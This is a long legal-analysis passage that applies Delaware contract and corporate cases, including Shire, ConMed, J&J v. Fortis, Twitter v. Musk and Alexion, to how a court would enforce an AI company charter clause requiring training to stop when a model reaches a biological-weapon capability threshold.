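The opinion clause, however, requires only one favorable opinion. Suppose a model has reached the Threshold, and each honest tester has a 30 percent chance of mistakenly clearing it. If the company hires three testers whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one clears the model is about 66 percent. That tester would have acted in good faith, so its opinion would pass the test from Williams. The stockholder would have to argue that the company breached its own implied duty of good faith by going from firm to firm until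 it got the answer it wanted.

The merger agreement in Williams avoided this by naming Latham. Cravath was willing to give a "should" opinion, but that opinion would not have met the condition. An AI company's charter could likewise name one tester, as version C does, or require the company to disclose every tester it consulted and what each one concluded.

The court would also consider what the company told the second tester. If the company handed over the first report and asked for a fresh assessment, the court could give the second opinion substantial weight. If it hid the first report and test results that the second tester needed, the facts would begin to resemble those in Hexion. And if it asked only whether the board could reasonably accept an earlier favorable report, the answer could not make up for bad faith in that report.

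A charter should also specify how confident the tester must be. Baker Botts was unsure what "reasonably likely" meant, and Rosenwasser decided to "call it more likely than not". An AI tester that chose its own standard could clear a model it thought had a 45 percent chance of being above the Threshold.

### Drafts, instructions and messages

In Boardwalk, the investors had both the opinion and evidence of how Baker Botts had prepared it. A stockholder challenging a tester's opinion would want the same kinds of records.

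| Record | What it showed in Boardwalk | What a judge might look for at an AI company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement letter | It noted that Rosenwasser had drafted the option, but the firm saw no conflict | The tester's fee, its other work for the company, and any bonus for a favorable result |
| Successive drafts | An early draft assumed that the pipelines would bring cases that lowered their own rates; a later one simply assumed that they charged the maximum | A finding that weakened after the company commented, or an assumption that replaced a failed test |
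| Messages sent with data | Johnson wrote that his analysis would "get us where we need to go" | Instructions about which model version, prompts or results to use |
| Private notes | A Baker Botts partner wrote "no effect–screw min", and the last word could mean the minority investors | Testers' doubts that do not appear in the final report |
| Timetable | Loews wanted a commitment by April 20, although the regulator was likely to give more guidance in July | A deadline set by the training schedule when a better test was weeks away |

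None of these records would be conclusive alone. Clients often comment on drafts, and professionals argue before they agree. Latham also reversed its earlier view completely, but its lawyers could explain what had changed and show the work they had done since. A tester that changed its mind about a model would need to do the same.

The company might try to keep such records private by having its lawyers hire the tester and then claiming privilege over their communications. That would be risky if the company needed the tester's opinion to show that it had complied with the charter, because a judge might not let it rely on the opinion while withholding the instructions and drafts behind it.

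## Contracts that turn on a safety concern: the Shire case

The investors in Boardwalk used private messages to show how a law firm had reached its opinion. Internal messages can also show what a company believed about the safety of its product. The Court of Chancery relied heavily on such records in two cases where a buyer had stopped developing a product and refused to make further payments to the product's former owners. The drug company Shire lost its case, while ConMed, which makes surgical instruments, won.

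### The definition and the burden of proof

In 2012 Shire bought FerroKin BioSciences for about $95 million, plus up to $225 million in milestone payments. FerroKin was developing deferitazole, a drug that removes excess iron from patients who depend on blood transfusions. Shire would owe $45 million when it began Phase III trials, the large studies that come before an application for approval. The contract also treated this milestone as achieved if the trials had not begun by December 31, 2015, "other than as a result of a Fundamental Circumstance".

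The contract in *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Shire US Holdings, Inc.* (McCormick, 2020) defined a Fundamental Circumstance as "a material safety or efficacy concern" that would reasonably be expected to make it impracticable to produce and sell the drug or to get it approved. Shire had wanted the term to cover any concern that Shire determined, "in its sole and absolute discretion", would have those effects. FerroKin objected that this would leave it with little protection, and Shire conceded. Shire's proposal resembled version B of the sample clause without the good-faith requirement, while the definition it accepted was closer to version A.

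Shire argued that the sellers had to prove that no Fundamental Circumstance had occurred. McCormick disagreed. A claimant must prove an event that creates a duty, but a party that wants to escape an existing duty must prove the event that ends it. Shire's duty to pay arose automatically on the deadline, and only a Fundamental Circumstance could end it, so Shire had the burden of proof.

A drafter could use an automatic deadline like FerroKin's to shift the burden that version A puts on the stockholder to the company. The charter might require training to stop once it has used a stated amount of computing power, unless the company shows that the model is below the Threshold.

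### The evidence about deferitazole

The drug lowered iron in the liver, but in one trial iron in the heart rose. By late March 2013, 12 of 57 patients had symptoms of nerve damage, such as numbness or tingling. Most cases were mild or moderate, but higher doses seemed to cause more cases. In February 2014, a two-year study found kidney tumors, some malignant, in male rats.

Shire had good reasons to take the tumors seriously. The rats had been exposed to much less of the drug than patients in the trials, so there was no safety margin. Shire's senior safety committee voted to stop giving the drug to patients, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then put all trials on hold.

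Other evidence suggested that the tumors did not indicate a risk to people. Nearly all male rats develop a kidney disease by age two, and it can cause tumors without any drug. Shire's development team, which had consulted an outside pathologist, wanted to continue the trials. In June 2014 a panel of outside experts concluded that the findings were unlikely to indicate a cancer risk for humans unless the drug also damaged their kidneys. Shire's director of toxicology thought this put the company "in a better position than anticipated".

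Shire's executives were worried about money well before the rat study. In 2013 they expected a $700 million revenue gap by 2017. Deferitazole was going to be the company's most expensive research program in 2014, at about $58 million, and Shire estimated its net present value at minus $21 million. When one executive asked by email why they were still working on it, a colleague, Howard Mayer, agreed with him but added that "the analysts apparently love this program!" Two weeks later, the committee that set research priorities postponed the next trial, which cut about $28.5 million from the 2014 budget.

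The planned start of Phase III kept moving:

| Date of Shire's plan | Planned start of Phase III | Latest reason for delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2012 | Late 2013 | None |
| Spring 2013 | Early 2015 | Shire switched patients to two doses a day |
| January 2014 | May 2016 | Shire postponed the next trial |
| July 2014 | Mid-2017 or later | The rat study and the FDA's hold |

### A ruling about causation

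McCormick assumed, without deciding, that the tumors or the FDA's hold amounted to a Fundamental Circumstance. She found that they had not caused Shire to miss the deadline, because Shire had postponed Phase III until May 2016 before anyone there knew about the tumors. She ordered Shire to pay the $45 million with interest.

Philip Vickers, who chaired the priorities committee, testified that the May 2016 date had not been "set in stone". McCormick gave more weight to records from the time, including minutes, a presentation that called the delay "planned", and a memo to the sellers' representative that gave May 2016 as the current plan. Paul Streck, a Shire vice president, had written the memo sixteen days before the company learned of the tumors, when nobody could have known the date would matter in a lawsuit about them.

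On appeal, Shire's *Appellants' Opening Brief* (2021) called the award a windfall for the sellers of a failed drug. Shire argued that once a Fundamental Circumstance prevented the trials altogether, earlier delays no longer mattered. The sellers answered that they had given up control of the drug in return for a deadline with one narrow exception. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in a short order, *Shire US Holdings, Inc. v. Shareholder Representative Services LLC* (Traynor, 2021), which adopted McCormick's reasoning.

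Shire's argument has some force. If the hold would have lasted past the deadline, either the hold or the earlier delays alone would have made Shire miss it. The party that has to prove what caused the failure, here Shire, is then likely to lose. The sample clause does not mention causes, so a judge applying version A could not avoid the scientific question by ruling on causation.

### The "justification outline"

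Shire's files also showed how it had built its case for a Fundamental Circumstance. In April 2014 Mayer warned Vickers that ending the program without a clear safety or efficacy reason could trigger a significant payment. According to an internal update in June, the FDA's refusal to lift its hold would probably be a Fundamental Circumstance, but the argument based on the drug's combined problems was "not as clear cut".

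Streck started to assemble a history of the program only after Shire formally ended the suspended trials in July. By September the history had become a "Fundamental Circumstance Justification Outline", and in October an internal message said it would probably be used in "legal proceedings with FerroKin". Shire never sent the FDA the information it had asked for, so the FDA had not refused to lift its hold. When Shire sent the sellers formal notice in February 2015, it therefore relied largely on the argument that its own staff had considered less clear.

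According to Shareholder Representative Services' *Appellee's Answering Brief* (2021), several employees disagreed with claims in the outline, and Shire later told the FDA that its decision "was not based on safety concerns". That is the sellers' account, and McCormick did not rule on it. The worry about cancer was probably genuine in February 2014, when the safety committee overruled the development team. It is much less clear that approval was still impracticable a year later, after the outside experts had reported.

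### ConMed's surgical clips

ConMed bought the start-up EndoDynamix in 2014 for its SureClip, an instrument that closes blood vessels with clips during keyhole surgery. ConMed had paid the sellers $9 million by the time it abandoned the device in 2016. The sellers could then demand their remaining payments early, with a few exceptions. One exception applied if ConMed had made a "commercially reasonable determination", in its "sole discretion", that the device posed a risk of injury to patients or surgeons.

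McCormick, by then the court's chancellor, ruled for ConMed after a seven-day trial in *Menn v. ConMed Corporation* (McCormick, 2022). The parties disagreed about whether the clause required an honest belief or a reasonable one. She found that ConMed had proved its belief was both honest and reasonable.

The written evidence of danger went back years. Before the purchase, ConMed listed the design's problems in a schedule to the contract. In March 2015 its project leader recorded that a clip might close only partly around a vessel. The next month Dennis Blom, a surgeon who had tried the device on pigs, wrote that parts of the design made it "more dangerous". An independent laboratory and an outside consultant also reported problems with how the clips closed. Blom later testified as ConMed's expert, and McCormick could compare his testimony with what he had written six years earlier.

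The sellers had helpful documents too. In June 2015, 12 of 15 surgeons said they would buy the device, although 14 of the 15 failed it on at least one point. When managers stopped the work in early 2016, they wrote that ConMed would not sell a clip applier with a steel handle and that the device might not be "the right product for the market". One executive listed ways to avoid further payments to the sellers. McCormick still found that the safety concern was genuine, because engineers and outsiders had recorded it since 2014. Unlike whoever wrote Shire's outline, ConMed's engineers had written their warnings while still trying to get the product to market.

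McCormick also reasoned that ConMed had no financial incentive to scrap a product in which it had invested so much. This argument is less persuasive, because money already spent is not a reason to continue, and once ConMed wanted to stop, stopping for a safety reason could save it the remaining payments.

### Reading an AI company's records

Shire and ConMed stood to save money if their products were dangerous, but an AI company bound by the sample clause would save money if its model were not. A judge should therefore be more skeptical of the AI company's reassuring memos than of its alarming ones. A safety researcher's report that novices did much better with the model would be inconvenient for the AI company, as the toxicologist's relief about the tumors was for Shire.

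The equivalent of Shire's outline would be a memo, written after the company has worked out what a pause would cost, that gives its first explanation of why the model is below the Threshold. Suppose testers report in March that the model doubled the number of novices who completed an exercise. In April the finance department estimates that a pause would cost $2 billion. In May the company writes a memo arguing that the exercise was too easy to count. That criticism might be correct, but the judge would want to know why nobody made it in March. It would be much more convincing if the testers had raised it in February, before they had any results.

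Candid records have some advantages over testimony. Shire's witnesses testified almost six years after the decision to postpone the clinical trial, when they knew which facts would help the company. People writing emails at the time usually did not know that. Emails are also dated, so a judge can work out who knew what when a decision was made. But testimony still matters, because someone has to explain what a short message meant, and a witness whose account matches the records is more believable.

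Records become less reliable once people expect a judge to read them. Researchers who know that the charter contains a capability threshold may write with a lawsuit in mind, and managers may tell them to write less. The judge could then look at what the company did. If it allowed only a few vetted employees to use a model and delayed a profitable release, it probably took the danger seriously, even if its memos suggested otherwise.

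Shire had to notify the sellers promptly, and give its reasons, if it believed that a Fundamental Circumstance had occurred. An AI company's charter could similarly require the safety team to record its view of each model before the board discusses it.

### Earlier public statements

The sellers argued that ConMed could not now call SureClip dangerous because it had twice certified to the FDA that the device was safe and effective. McCormick rejected this, partly because ConMed had been comparing SureClip with a product already on the market, which is different from assessing whether it could injure someone. The application had also earned the sellers $4 million in milestone payments.

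AI companies make comparisons like this too, when they say that a new model adds little risk beyond the previous one. That does not show that the new model is below the Threshold, because the previous model may have been just below the Threshold or already past it.

An outright announcement that a model has dangerous biological capabilities would help the stockholder more. But after Menn, a judge would probably not treat the announcement as conclusive, particularly if it used a lower threshold than the charter does.

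### Worried staff and capable models

An AI company would object that a message expressing worry proves only that its author was worried. The contracts in Shire and Menn referred to a "concern" and a "determination", so what people believed was part of the question, whereas Version A depends on what the model can do. Four days after Shire learned of the rat tumors, Vickers wrote that the company might need to make "a more drastic decision" about deferitazole. His email is good evidence of what executives were thinking, but almost no evidence of whether the drug causes cancer in humans.

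Worrying is also part of a safety researcher's job. Suppose the judge puts the chance that a model has reached the Threshold at 30 percent before seeing any messages. Suppose also that, on a large safety team, somebody sends an alarmed message about 90 percent of models that have reached the Threshold and 60 percent of those that have not. Such a message would raise the judge's estimate only to 39 percent, and the stockholder would still lose.

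A message carries more weight if its author tested the model and reported a result that others can check. "Twenty of 100 novices finished with the model and ten without it" is better evidence than "this model scares me". Even a vague message could lead the stockholder to a test that the company had not disclosed. The judge would then have to weigh the test itself, probably with help from rival experts.

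Staff messages would matter more under version B, where the question is the directors' good faith, because they could show what the directors knew.

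## A test that goes out of date: Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis

A test written into a charter may no longer measure what its drafters cared about when someone sues over it years later. Delaware's courts recently dealt with this problem in Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis, a dispute over surgical robots. The buyer of a robot company had promised to pay its former owners more if a regulator cleared the robots by a particular route, but the regulator then closed that route to one of the robots. The case also has one of the fullest recent trial records on a complex technology.

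### What the robots had to achieve

Johnson & Johnson (J&J) makes surgical instruments and was losing ground to the makers of da Vinci, the leading surgical robot. J&J's own robot, Verb, kept falling behind schedule. In 2019 J&J bought Auris Health, a start-up led by Frederic Moll, who had founded the company behind da Vinci. J&J paid $3.4 billion upfront and promised up to $2.35 billion more.

Auris had two robots. iPlatform, still a prototype, had six arms mounted beneath the operating table, and Auris designed it first for surgery through small cuts in the abdomen. Monarch steered a flexible tube through the airways to reach growths deep in the lungs. Of the promised $2.35 billion, $1 billion depended on sales and the rest on clearances from the FDA:

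| Robot | What the FDA had to clear it for | Deadline | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iPlatform | One upper and one lower abdominal operation | End of 2021 | $400 million |
| iPlatform | A more complex operation in each of four fields | End of 2023 | $150 million each |
| Either | Removing diseased tissue from the digestive tract through an endoscope | End of 2023 | $150 million |
| Monarch | Procedures on the urinary tract | End of 2020 | $100 million |
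| Monarch | Destroying diseased soft tissue | End of 2022 | $100 million |

The contract required a "510(k) premarket notification" for each of these milestones. In this notification, a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A manufacturer whose device has no such equivalent can use the De Novo route, which usually requires more data and a longer review.

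J&J also promised to pursue the clearances with the efforts it usually gave its own "priority" devices. Velys, a robot for orthopedic surgery, was the only comparable device J&J could name. iPlatform and Monarch met none of their milestones in time. Fortis Advisors, representing Auris's former stockholders, sued in October 2020.

### How the judge learned about surgical robots

The Court of Chancery held a ten-day trial in January 2024 with 23 fact witnesses, nine experts and 6,209 exhibits. Its September opinion, *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson* (Will, 2024), is 145 pages long, according to *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson et al*, a page by Ross Aronstam & Moritz, a law firm on the winning side.

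Vice Chancellor Will took basic definitions of the operations from hospital websites. To decide what iPlatform could do, she relied mainly on the people who had built and used it, and on reports of practice operations on human cadavers. David Mintz, the engineer who led the project, explained why the team had chosen a long, thin arm and what the tradeoffs were. Barry Gardiner, a surgeon who had performed more than 30,000 operations, described his own sessions with the robot. Both men stood to gain if Fortis won, but Will believed them, Mintz partly because he spoke candidly about the robot's faults.

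J&J's technical expert, Moiz Khan, argued that the design had fatal flaws. He had reviewed some of the documents and videos but had never operated the robot and had seen it only once, in passing. Will gave his criticisms little weight. In a case about an AI model, a court could likewise give little weight to an expert who has only read the company's test reports. A stockholder should therefore ask the court early to let an expert use the model itself.

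The robot's arms could collide, it ran hot and its software was sometimes unstable. But Will distinguished a robot that was ready to sell from one that could safely and effectively perform the operations named in the contract. In September 2021, J&J had written that the next version should be capable of an upper abdominal operation for acid reflux and a lower abdominal hernia repair. Those two procedures would have satisfied the first milestone. Khan agreed that "capable" meant safe, effective and able to complete the procedure.

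The same distinction matters under the sample clause. A model can be too slow, expensive or unreliable to sell and still give novices substantial help, so listing the model's commercial defects would not rebut the stockholder's case.

Some of the evidence supporting Fortis came from the conduct it complained about. Soon after the purchase, J&J pitted iPlatform against Verb in an exercise called Project Manhattan. Eight surgeons, most of whom knew Verb but had never used iPlatform, performed seven kinds of operation. Auris's engineers stopped their planned work and patched the iPlatform prototype with what Mintz called the equivalent of "Band-Aids, duct tape, and baling wire". Both robots completed every operation. J&J then chose iPlatform, added parts of Verb to it, and moved more than 200 Verb employees onto the project. Within a year, every engineer on the original clinical engineering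 team had left.

Will held that Project Manhattan alone breached J&J's promise about efforts, since J&J had never put Velys through anything similar. She also treated iPlatform's results as evidence that it would probably have reached its milestones. An AI company's commercial testing could help a stockholder in the same way. If the company had tested how well its model and a rival's worked as laboratory assistants, to win customers, the results might reveal more than its safety tests did.

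J&J had not kept or produced records of hundreds of iPlatform sessions. Fortis asked Will to infer that the missing records were favorable to the robot. She declined because she did not find that J&J had destroyed evidence recklessly or intentionally, but she also refused to infer that the sessions had failed. This did not hurt Fortis, which had plenty of other evidence. Under version A, a stockholder whose case depended on lost test logs could lose if the court treated them the same way. Under the "ruled out" variant, the missing logs would probably hurt the company, because it would have the burden of proof.

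J&J's explanation for the failure had also changed. When it wrote the value of the iPlatform milestones down to zero in April 2020, it blamed the FDA's change of route in an internal memo. It developed its account of fatal technical flaws only after Fortis sued, which Will called "tactical backfilling". Before the purchase, J&J's engineers and an outside consultant had examined the robot, and J&J had estimated an 85 percent chance of meeting the first milestone.

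Will used those early estimates to calculate damages. She averaged the figures from J&J and Auris's financial adviser. The averages were 75 percent for the first milestone and 80 percent for the other five she attributed to iPlatform, so she awarded $300 million of the first $400 million and $600 million of the other $750 million. With damages for fraud and some interest, the total came to about $1.01 billion. A judge can reduce a payment in this way to reflect uncertainty, but under the sample clause the judge has to decide whether the model has reached the Threshold.

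### The findings on appeal

The Delaware Supreme Court decided J&J's appeal in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026). It reviewed questions of law de novo but would overturn a finding of fact only for clear error. J&J mostly argued about the contract rather than contesting the findings about its own conduct. It said a list of ten factors, including profitability and safety, let it decide how hard to pursue the milestones. According to Potter Anderson's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, the court replied that the factors let J&J choose among reasonable paths to the milestones, but not predictably undermine the milestones for other business goals.

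The court also upheld the finding of fraud. In January 2019, J&J's chief executive had told Moll that Monarch's tissue milestone was highly certain. He did not mention that a patient had recently died in a study of the catheter Monarch needed to meet that milestone, or that the FDA was investigating.

J&J came closest to attacking the technical findings when it argued that the damages for the later milestones rested on a "daisy chain" of assumptions. The FDA would have had to clear iPlatform by the De Novo route, in time, and then accept it as the predecessor for later applications, and the robot would have had to meet the later deadlines. The objection has some mathematical force, because four independent steps that are each 80 percent likely have only a 41 percent chance of all happening. But these steps were not independent, since a robot that did well at one stage was more likely to do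 well at the next. The Supreme Court let the damages for the later milestones stand.

A company could make the same argument about a capability threshold. The stockholder might have to prove that novices did better in a laboratory exercise, that the exercise resembles work on a weapon, and that the testers measured the effect properly. A judge could find each point more likely than not and still have reason to doubt that all three are true. The company should make this argument at trial, because an appeals court is unlikely to recalculate the probabilities.

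### The route that closed

In August 2019, four months after J&J completed the purchase, the FDA told J&J that new surgical robots could no longer use the 510(k) route. In January 2020, it confirmed that iPlatform could use the De Novo route. J&J's regulatory staff had predicted "no significant timeline differences" for Verb, and Auris had allowed five spare months before its first deadline. Once iPlatform had De Novo clearance, it could use the 510(k) route for later operations, with itself as the predecessor.

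The first milestone still required 510(k) clearance, which iPlatform could no longer get. Will relied on the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which Delaware courts can use to fill a gap when something happens that the parties did not foresee and their contract does not address. She reasoned that the parties had wanted FDA approval, had never discussed another route, and would not have written "510(k)" if they had known that route would close. She held that J&J had to pursue De Novo clearance for the first milestone. She also accepted the estimate of Wittwer, a regulatory expert, that the change would add only about two months.

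The Supreme Court reversed this part of the decision. LeGrow wrote that the covenant does not cover developments that the parties could have anticipated but "simply failed to consider." The FDA had announced in November 2018, before the parties signed, that it planned to modernize the 510(k) program. The contract repeatedly tied the milestones to 510(k) clearance and left Auris's stockholders with the risk that FDA "developments" would affect that route, so there was no gap for the covenant to fill.

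The result is harsh on Auris, which had asked the FDA about the announcement and heard that the 510(k) route was still appropriate. Will's finding that the change made little practical difference was also upheld on appeal, but that finding could not alter what the contract required. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors* summarizes the best argument for the court's approach, which is that the FDA's routes differ greatly in risk, cost and timing, so a court should not impose a term that a party would not clearly have accepted. Auris could have avoided the problem by adding "or any other FDA marketing authorization".

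J&J owed nothing for the first milestone and argued that it therefore owed nothing for the later ones. The court disagreed and held that J&J had to pay for them, because iPlatform could still have met those milestones by the 510(k) route after an initial De Novo clearance, and J&J had expressly promised to pursue them. On January 26, 2026, the Court of Chancery entered a final judgment of about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), which represented Fortis.

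### When a benchmark stops measuring danger

A charter that names an AI benchmark could go out of date faster than the contract with Auris did. Models can saturate a benchmark, meaning they score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Its author may also find mistakes and publish a better version.

Suppose a charter requires a stop when a model scores 90 or more on a named test of 100 virology questions. The author later discovers that 15 of the official answers are wrong and issues a corrected test. A model that answers every question correctly scores 100 on the new test but 85 on the old one. If the charter specifies the old version, that model does not trigger the stop.

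A definition based on uplift can fail too. Suppose a model gives "substantial help" if novices who use it are at least twice as likely to complete an exercise as novices who have only the internet. When the stockholders approve the charter, 10 in 100 novices finish with the internet alone, so a model that raises the figure to 20 reaches the Threshold. Five years later, free AI tools have raised the internet-only figure to 55. A new model enables 99 in 100 to finish, 44 more than with the internet alone, but doubling the figure would require 110 in 100, so no model can reach the Threshold.

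The literal reading can also halt the training of a harmless model. If the 100 questions and their official answers leak online, a small model could memorize them and score 98. A trial might show that the model doesn't improve novices' performance, but the company would still have to suspend training.

After J&J's appeal, a judge would probably refuse to add an implied term to fix any of these clauses, because AI developers know that tests go out of date. Anthropic already plans to retire its DNA-screening test. The stockholder could reply that the Supreme Court was dealing with sophisticated parties who had negotiated every milestone, while someone who buys shares on the market negotiates nothing. The distinction is fair, but other investors also rely on the charter's public wording, and the company can amend it with a stockholder vote. The company would face the same difficulty if it asked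 the judge to imply a term excusing the small model.

The stockholder would have a better argument if the charter let the board choose the test. As in Baldwin, the directors would have to use that discretion in good faith. If the board replaced a trial with a saturated benchmark just as the trial results became worrying, it would be using its discretion to defeat the clause.

### Wording that allows for better tests

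Version A avoids much of this problem because it refers to what a model can do and names no test. Its weakness is that nobody knows in advance what evidence will be enough. A drafter could keep the ability as the trigger and use a test score only as evidence:

> The Corporation shall suspend training of any model that can give novices substantial help in making a biological weapon. A score of 90 or more on the Named Test is presumed to show that ability. A lower score creates no presumption. Any party may rely on other reliable evidence, including tests developed after this clause was adopted.

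Under this wording, the stockholder could use the corrected virology test to show that a model scoring 85 on the old one is dangerous. The company could use the trial with novices to rebut the presumption about the small model. The drawback is that a score would no longer settle the matter, so the parties might need experts on a question that a fixed cut-off would have resolved quickly.

The definition of uplift needs a different fix. The wording "at least 10 more novices in every 100" would give the same result as "doubling" for the original model, and it would also cover the model that raises completion from 55 to 99. It would work until more than 90 in 100 novices could finish without the model. A drafter could instead tie the comparison to the internet as it was on a certain date, but testers would struggle to recreate that internet years later.

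The charter could also let an independent body replace the Named Test, as long as the company could not use the replacement to rewrite the Threshold, as was the danger in Seavitt. It should state that the duty to stop continues while there is no usable test. Otherwise the company could argue that the trigger had disappeared with the test, just as Auris's first milestone disappeared when the FDA closed the 510(k) route.

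A promise about testing effort would also help. J&J had to match its usual practice for priority devices, so Will could compare its efforts with that practice. An AI company's charter could require it to put as much skill and computing power into drawing out dangerous abilities as it puts into drawing out the abilities it sells. If the company spent six weeks preparing a model for a coding benchmark and two days preparing it for a biology test, the judge could see the difference without deciding which biologist was right.

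## Competing experts: Twitter v. Musk and the Alexion case

Under version A, the stockholder's experts would need access to the company's model and test records before they could persuade a judge. The Court of Chancery dealt with a similar access problem in 2022, when Elon Musk tried to get out of buying Twitter. In a later dispute over a drug made by Alexion, the experts divided so neatly by side that the judge appointed her own expert.

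### The data behind Twitter's spam estimate

In April 2022 Musk agreed to buy Twitter for about $44 billion. Twitter had long told investors it estimated that fake and spam accounts made up fewer than 5 percent of the daily users it could show advertisements to. In July Musk announced that he was ending the deal, partly because he thought the true share was much higher. Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase, and Chancellor McCormick scheduled a five-day trial for October.

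Twitter's estimate came from human reviewers, who examined a random sample of about 9,000 accounts each quarter and used private information to decide which were spam. In an order of August 25, McCormick called the data requests from Musk's lawyers "absurdly broad". Read literally, they covered everything Twitter might have stored about roughly 200 million accounts for every day of nearly three years. She ordered Twitter to hand over the data on the 9,000 accounts it had reviewed for the last quarter of 2021. Ten days earlier, she had ordered Twitter to search the files of one former executive, Kayvon Beykpour, and refused Musk's request for the files of 21 other people.

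The sample was large enough. If 5 percent of all accounts were spam, chance alone would seldom move the estimate from a sample of 9,000 by more than half a percentage point. The bigger uncertainty was whether the reviewers could recognize spam, and an expert with their data could check that account by account.

Musk had commissioned estimates too. In his countersuit, he put spam at 33 percent of "visible accounts", a different group from daily users. Twitter replied that the software behind this figure had once rated Musk's account as a likely bot. At a hearing on September 27, Twitter's lawyer Bradley Wilson told the court that two firms working for Musk had reached much lower figures in early July, with CounterAction estimating 5.3 percent and Cyabra 11 percent.

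Both figures are above 5 percent, but one is about twice the other, even though the same client hired both firms. The lower figure, 5.3 percent, would have helped Musk very little. Twitter had described its own figure as an estimate that could be too low, and the merger agreement excused him only if an error was serious enough to do major damage to the business. Under the sample clause, by contrast, a model just over the Threshold triggers the same duty as one far beyond it.

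In early October Musk offered to pay the original price after all. McCormick paused the case, and Musk completed the purchase on October 27. The analysts never testified at a trial, and the court made no finding about spam.

### Access to a model, its logs and unreleased results

A stockholder who demanded every conversation anyone had had with a model would probably fare no better than Musk. A more realistic request would be for the records behind the board's conclusion: the prompts, the model's answers, the grades, the version tested and the number of refusals. Asking for a random sample of ordinary conversations might also be reasonable if the stockholder could explain what the expert would look for in them.

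The stockholder should ask separately for results the company did not publish. If the company ran five biology tests but described only the three with low scores in its system card, an expert who saw only the records behind the system card could not know about the other two.

Twitter's reviewers had already made the judgments Musk wanted to check. An AI company, by contrast, may never have run the test that would answer the question, so the stockholder's expert might have to run it. Delaware's discovery rules let a party inspect and test things the other side controls, and a judge could reasonably apply them to a model. The order would need to identify a saved copy of the model, because a model still in training changes from week to week. If the charter covers the underlying model, the expert would also need a version without the safeguards that block dangerous questions. The expert could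 work through a connection the company controls and would not normally need the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model.

Time would limit what the expert could do. McCormick scheduled the Twitter trial for about three months after the suit began. In that time an expert could rerun automated tests on a model, but would struggle to design a laboratory trial, recruit 150 novices and analyze the results. A stockholder who wanted a fast trial would have to rely more on the company's own tests.

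The company would have good reason to ask for confidentiality, because its testing methods may reveal trade secrets and the model's answers may contain information that would help someone make a weapon. To protect trade secrets, judges commonly let only outside lawyers and experts see the most sensitive material. To protect the weapons information, a judge could require the experts to work on the company's premises and take no copies. The stockholder might then never see the evidence that decided the case.

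Secrecy would also weaken the evidence. If the expert found that a model had guided novices through a difficult procedure, other biologists could not judge whether the procedure would work without seeing it. The court's rules presume that filings are public and require good cause to keep them confidential, so the judge would probably publish the number of novices who succeeded and withhold what they had learned to do.

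### Rules 702 and 706

Rule 702 of the Delaware Rules of Evidence governs all expert testimony. The witness must have specialized knowledge that helps the court, use enough facts and reliable methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. Rule 706 lets the judge appoint an expert. The judge may ask the parties for nominations but does not have to choose from them. The parties may question the appointed expert under oath before trial, cross-examine the expert at trial, and still call experts of their own. In a civil case the parties normally pay the appointed expert, in shares that the judge sets.

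The Delaware Supreme Court recently made Rule 702 stricter in practice. About 75,000 people with cancer had sued over the heartburn drug Zantac. The trial judge let their experts testify, treating doubts about how they had applied their methods as a matter for the jury. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling on July 10, 2025 (the date is from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had supported the drug companies). As Garcia and Tanner (2026) explain in *Setting the Standard*, the court rejected any presumption that expert testimony is admissible. The party calling an expert must show that the testimony is probably reliable.

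Garcia and Tanner expect the Zantac ruling to matter much less in the Court of Chancery, which has no juries to protect. In Beard Research (2009), a Chancery judge said that screening experts before they testify is less important when the judge will also decide the facts. Judges there still usually admit disputed experts, and Garcia and Tanner report that no Chancery opinion had cited the Zantac ruling as of July 2026.

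This practice would help a stockholder whose expert had used a new kind of test. Research on dangerous capabilities is young, and a strict judge could find something unreliable in almost any method. But weak testimony could also reach trial, and both sides would have to spend money answering it even though the judge might then ignore it.

Chancery judges exclude experts who offer legal conclusions. An expert who testified that a model "has reached the Threshold" would partly be interpreting the charter. The expert would be safer testifying that 20 of 100 novices finished the exercise with the model and 10 without it, and leaving the meaning of "substantial help" to the lawyers.

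### Dell and the judge's own number

When investors object to the price paid for their shares in a merger, Delaware law lets them ask the Court of Chancery to determine the fair value. In these appraisal cases, its judges have long dealt with experts who disagree wildly.

In 2013 the computer company Dell went private at $13.75 a share. The investors' expert, Bradford Cornell, valued the shares at $28.61, and the company's expert, Glenn Hubbard, at $12.68. Both were respected academics who estimated the value from Dell's future cash flows, yet their valuations of the whole company differed by about $28 billion. In 2016 Vice Chancellor Laster accepted some of each expert's assumptions, rejected others, and arrived at $17.62 a share.

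The Delaware Supreme Court expects this kind of independence. In Gonsalves v. Straight Arrow, a 1997 appraisal decision, it reversed a judge who had said in advance that he would adopt one side's valuation wholesale. But a judge who reaches his own valuation can also make mistakes. In 2017, the Supreme Court reversed Laster's valuation of Dell, mainly because he had given no weight to the price the buyers had paid.

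In an appraisal case, a judge who believes neither expert must still name a value, because the appraisal statute requires one. In a capability dispute, a judge who rejects both experts and has no other persuasive evidence must rule against the side with the burden of proof. That side is the stockholder under version A and probably the company under the "ruled out" variant.

Splitting the difference between the experts' estimates would be a particularly bad way to decide whether a threshold has been crossed. Suppose 10 in 100 novices succeed without the model, and the charter sets the threshold at 20 in 100 with it. The company's expert estimates 11. If the stockholder's expert estimates 25, the midpoint is 18 and training continues. If the stockholder's expert instead estimates 35, the midpoint is 23 and training must stop, so the stockholder would win by hiring a more extreme expert.

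### Alexion's canceled drug

Alexion bought the biotechnology company Syntimmune in 2018 for $400 million, and promised up to $800 million more if Syntimmune's experimental antibody reached eight milestones. Contaminated supplies and the pandemic delayed the program, as Paul, Weiss recounts. AstraZeneca, which had promised its shareholders $500 million a year in savings, acquired Alexion in July 2021. Alexion ended the program that December.

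In *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (2024), Vice Chancellor Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery held that Alexion broke its promise to make commercially reasonable efforts by dropping the antibody. Alexion pointed to disappointing data from a trial in healthy volunteers. But an outside consultant had concluded that the evidence was good enough to resume the trial, and Zurn found that the promised savings had influenced the decision. She also held that the antibody had already reached its first milestone, for which Alexion owed $130 million.

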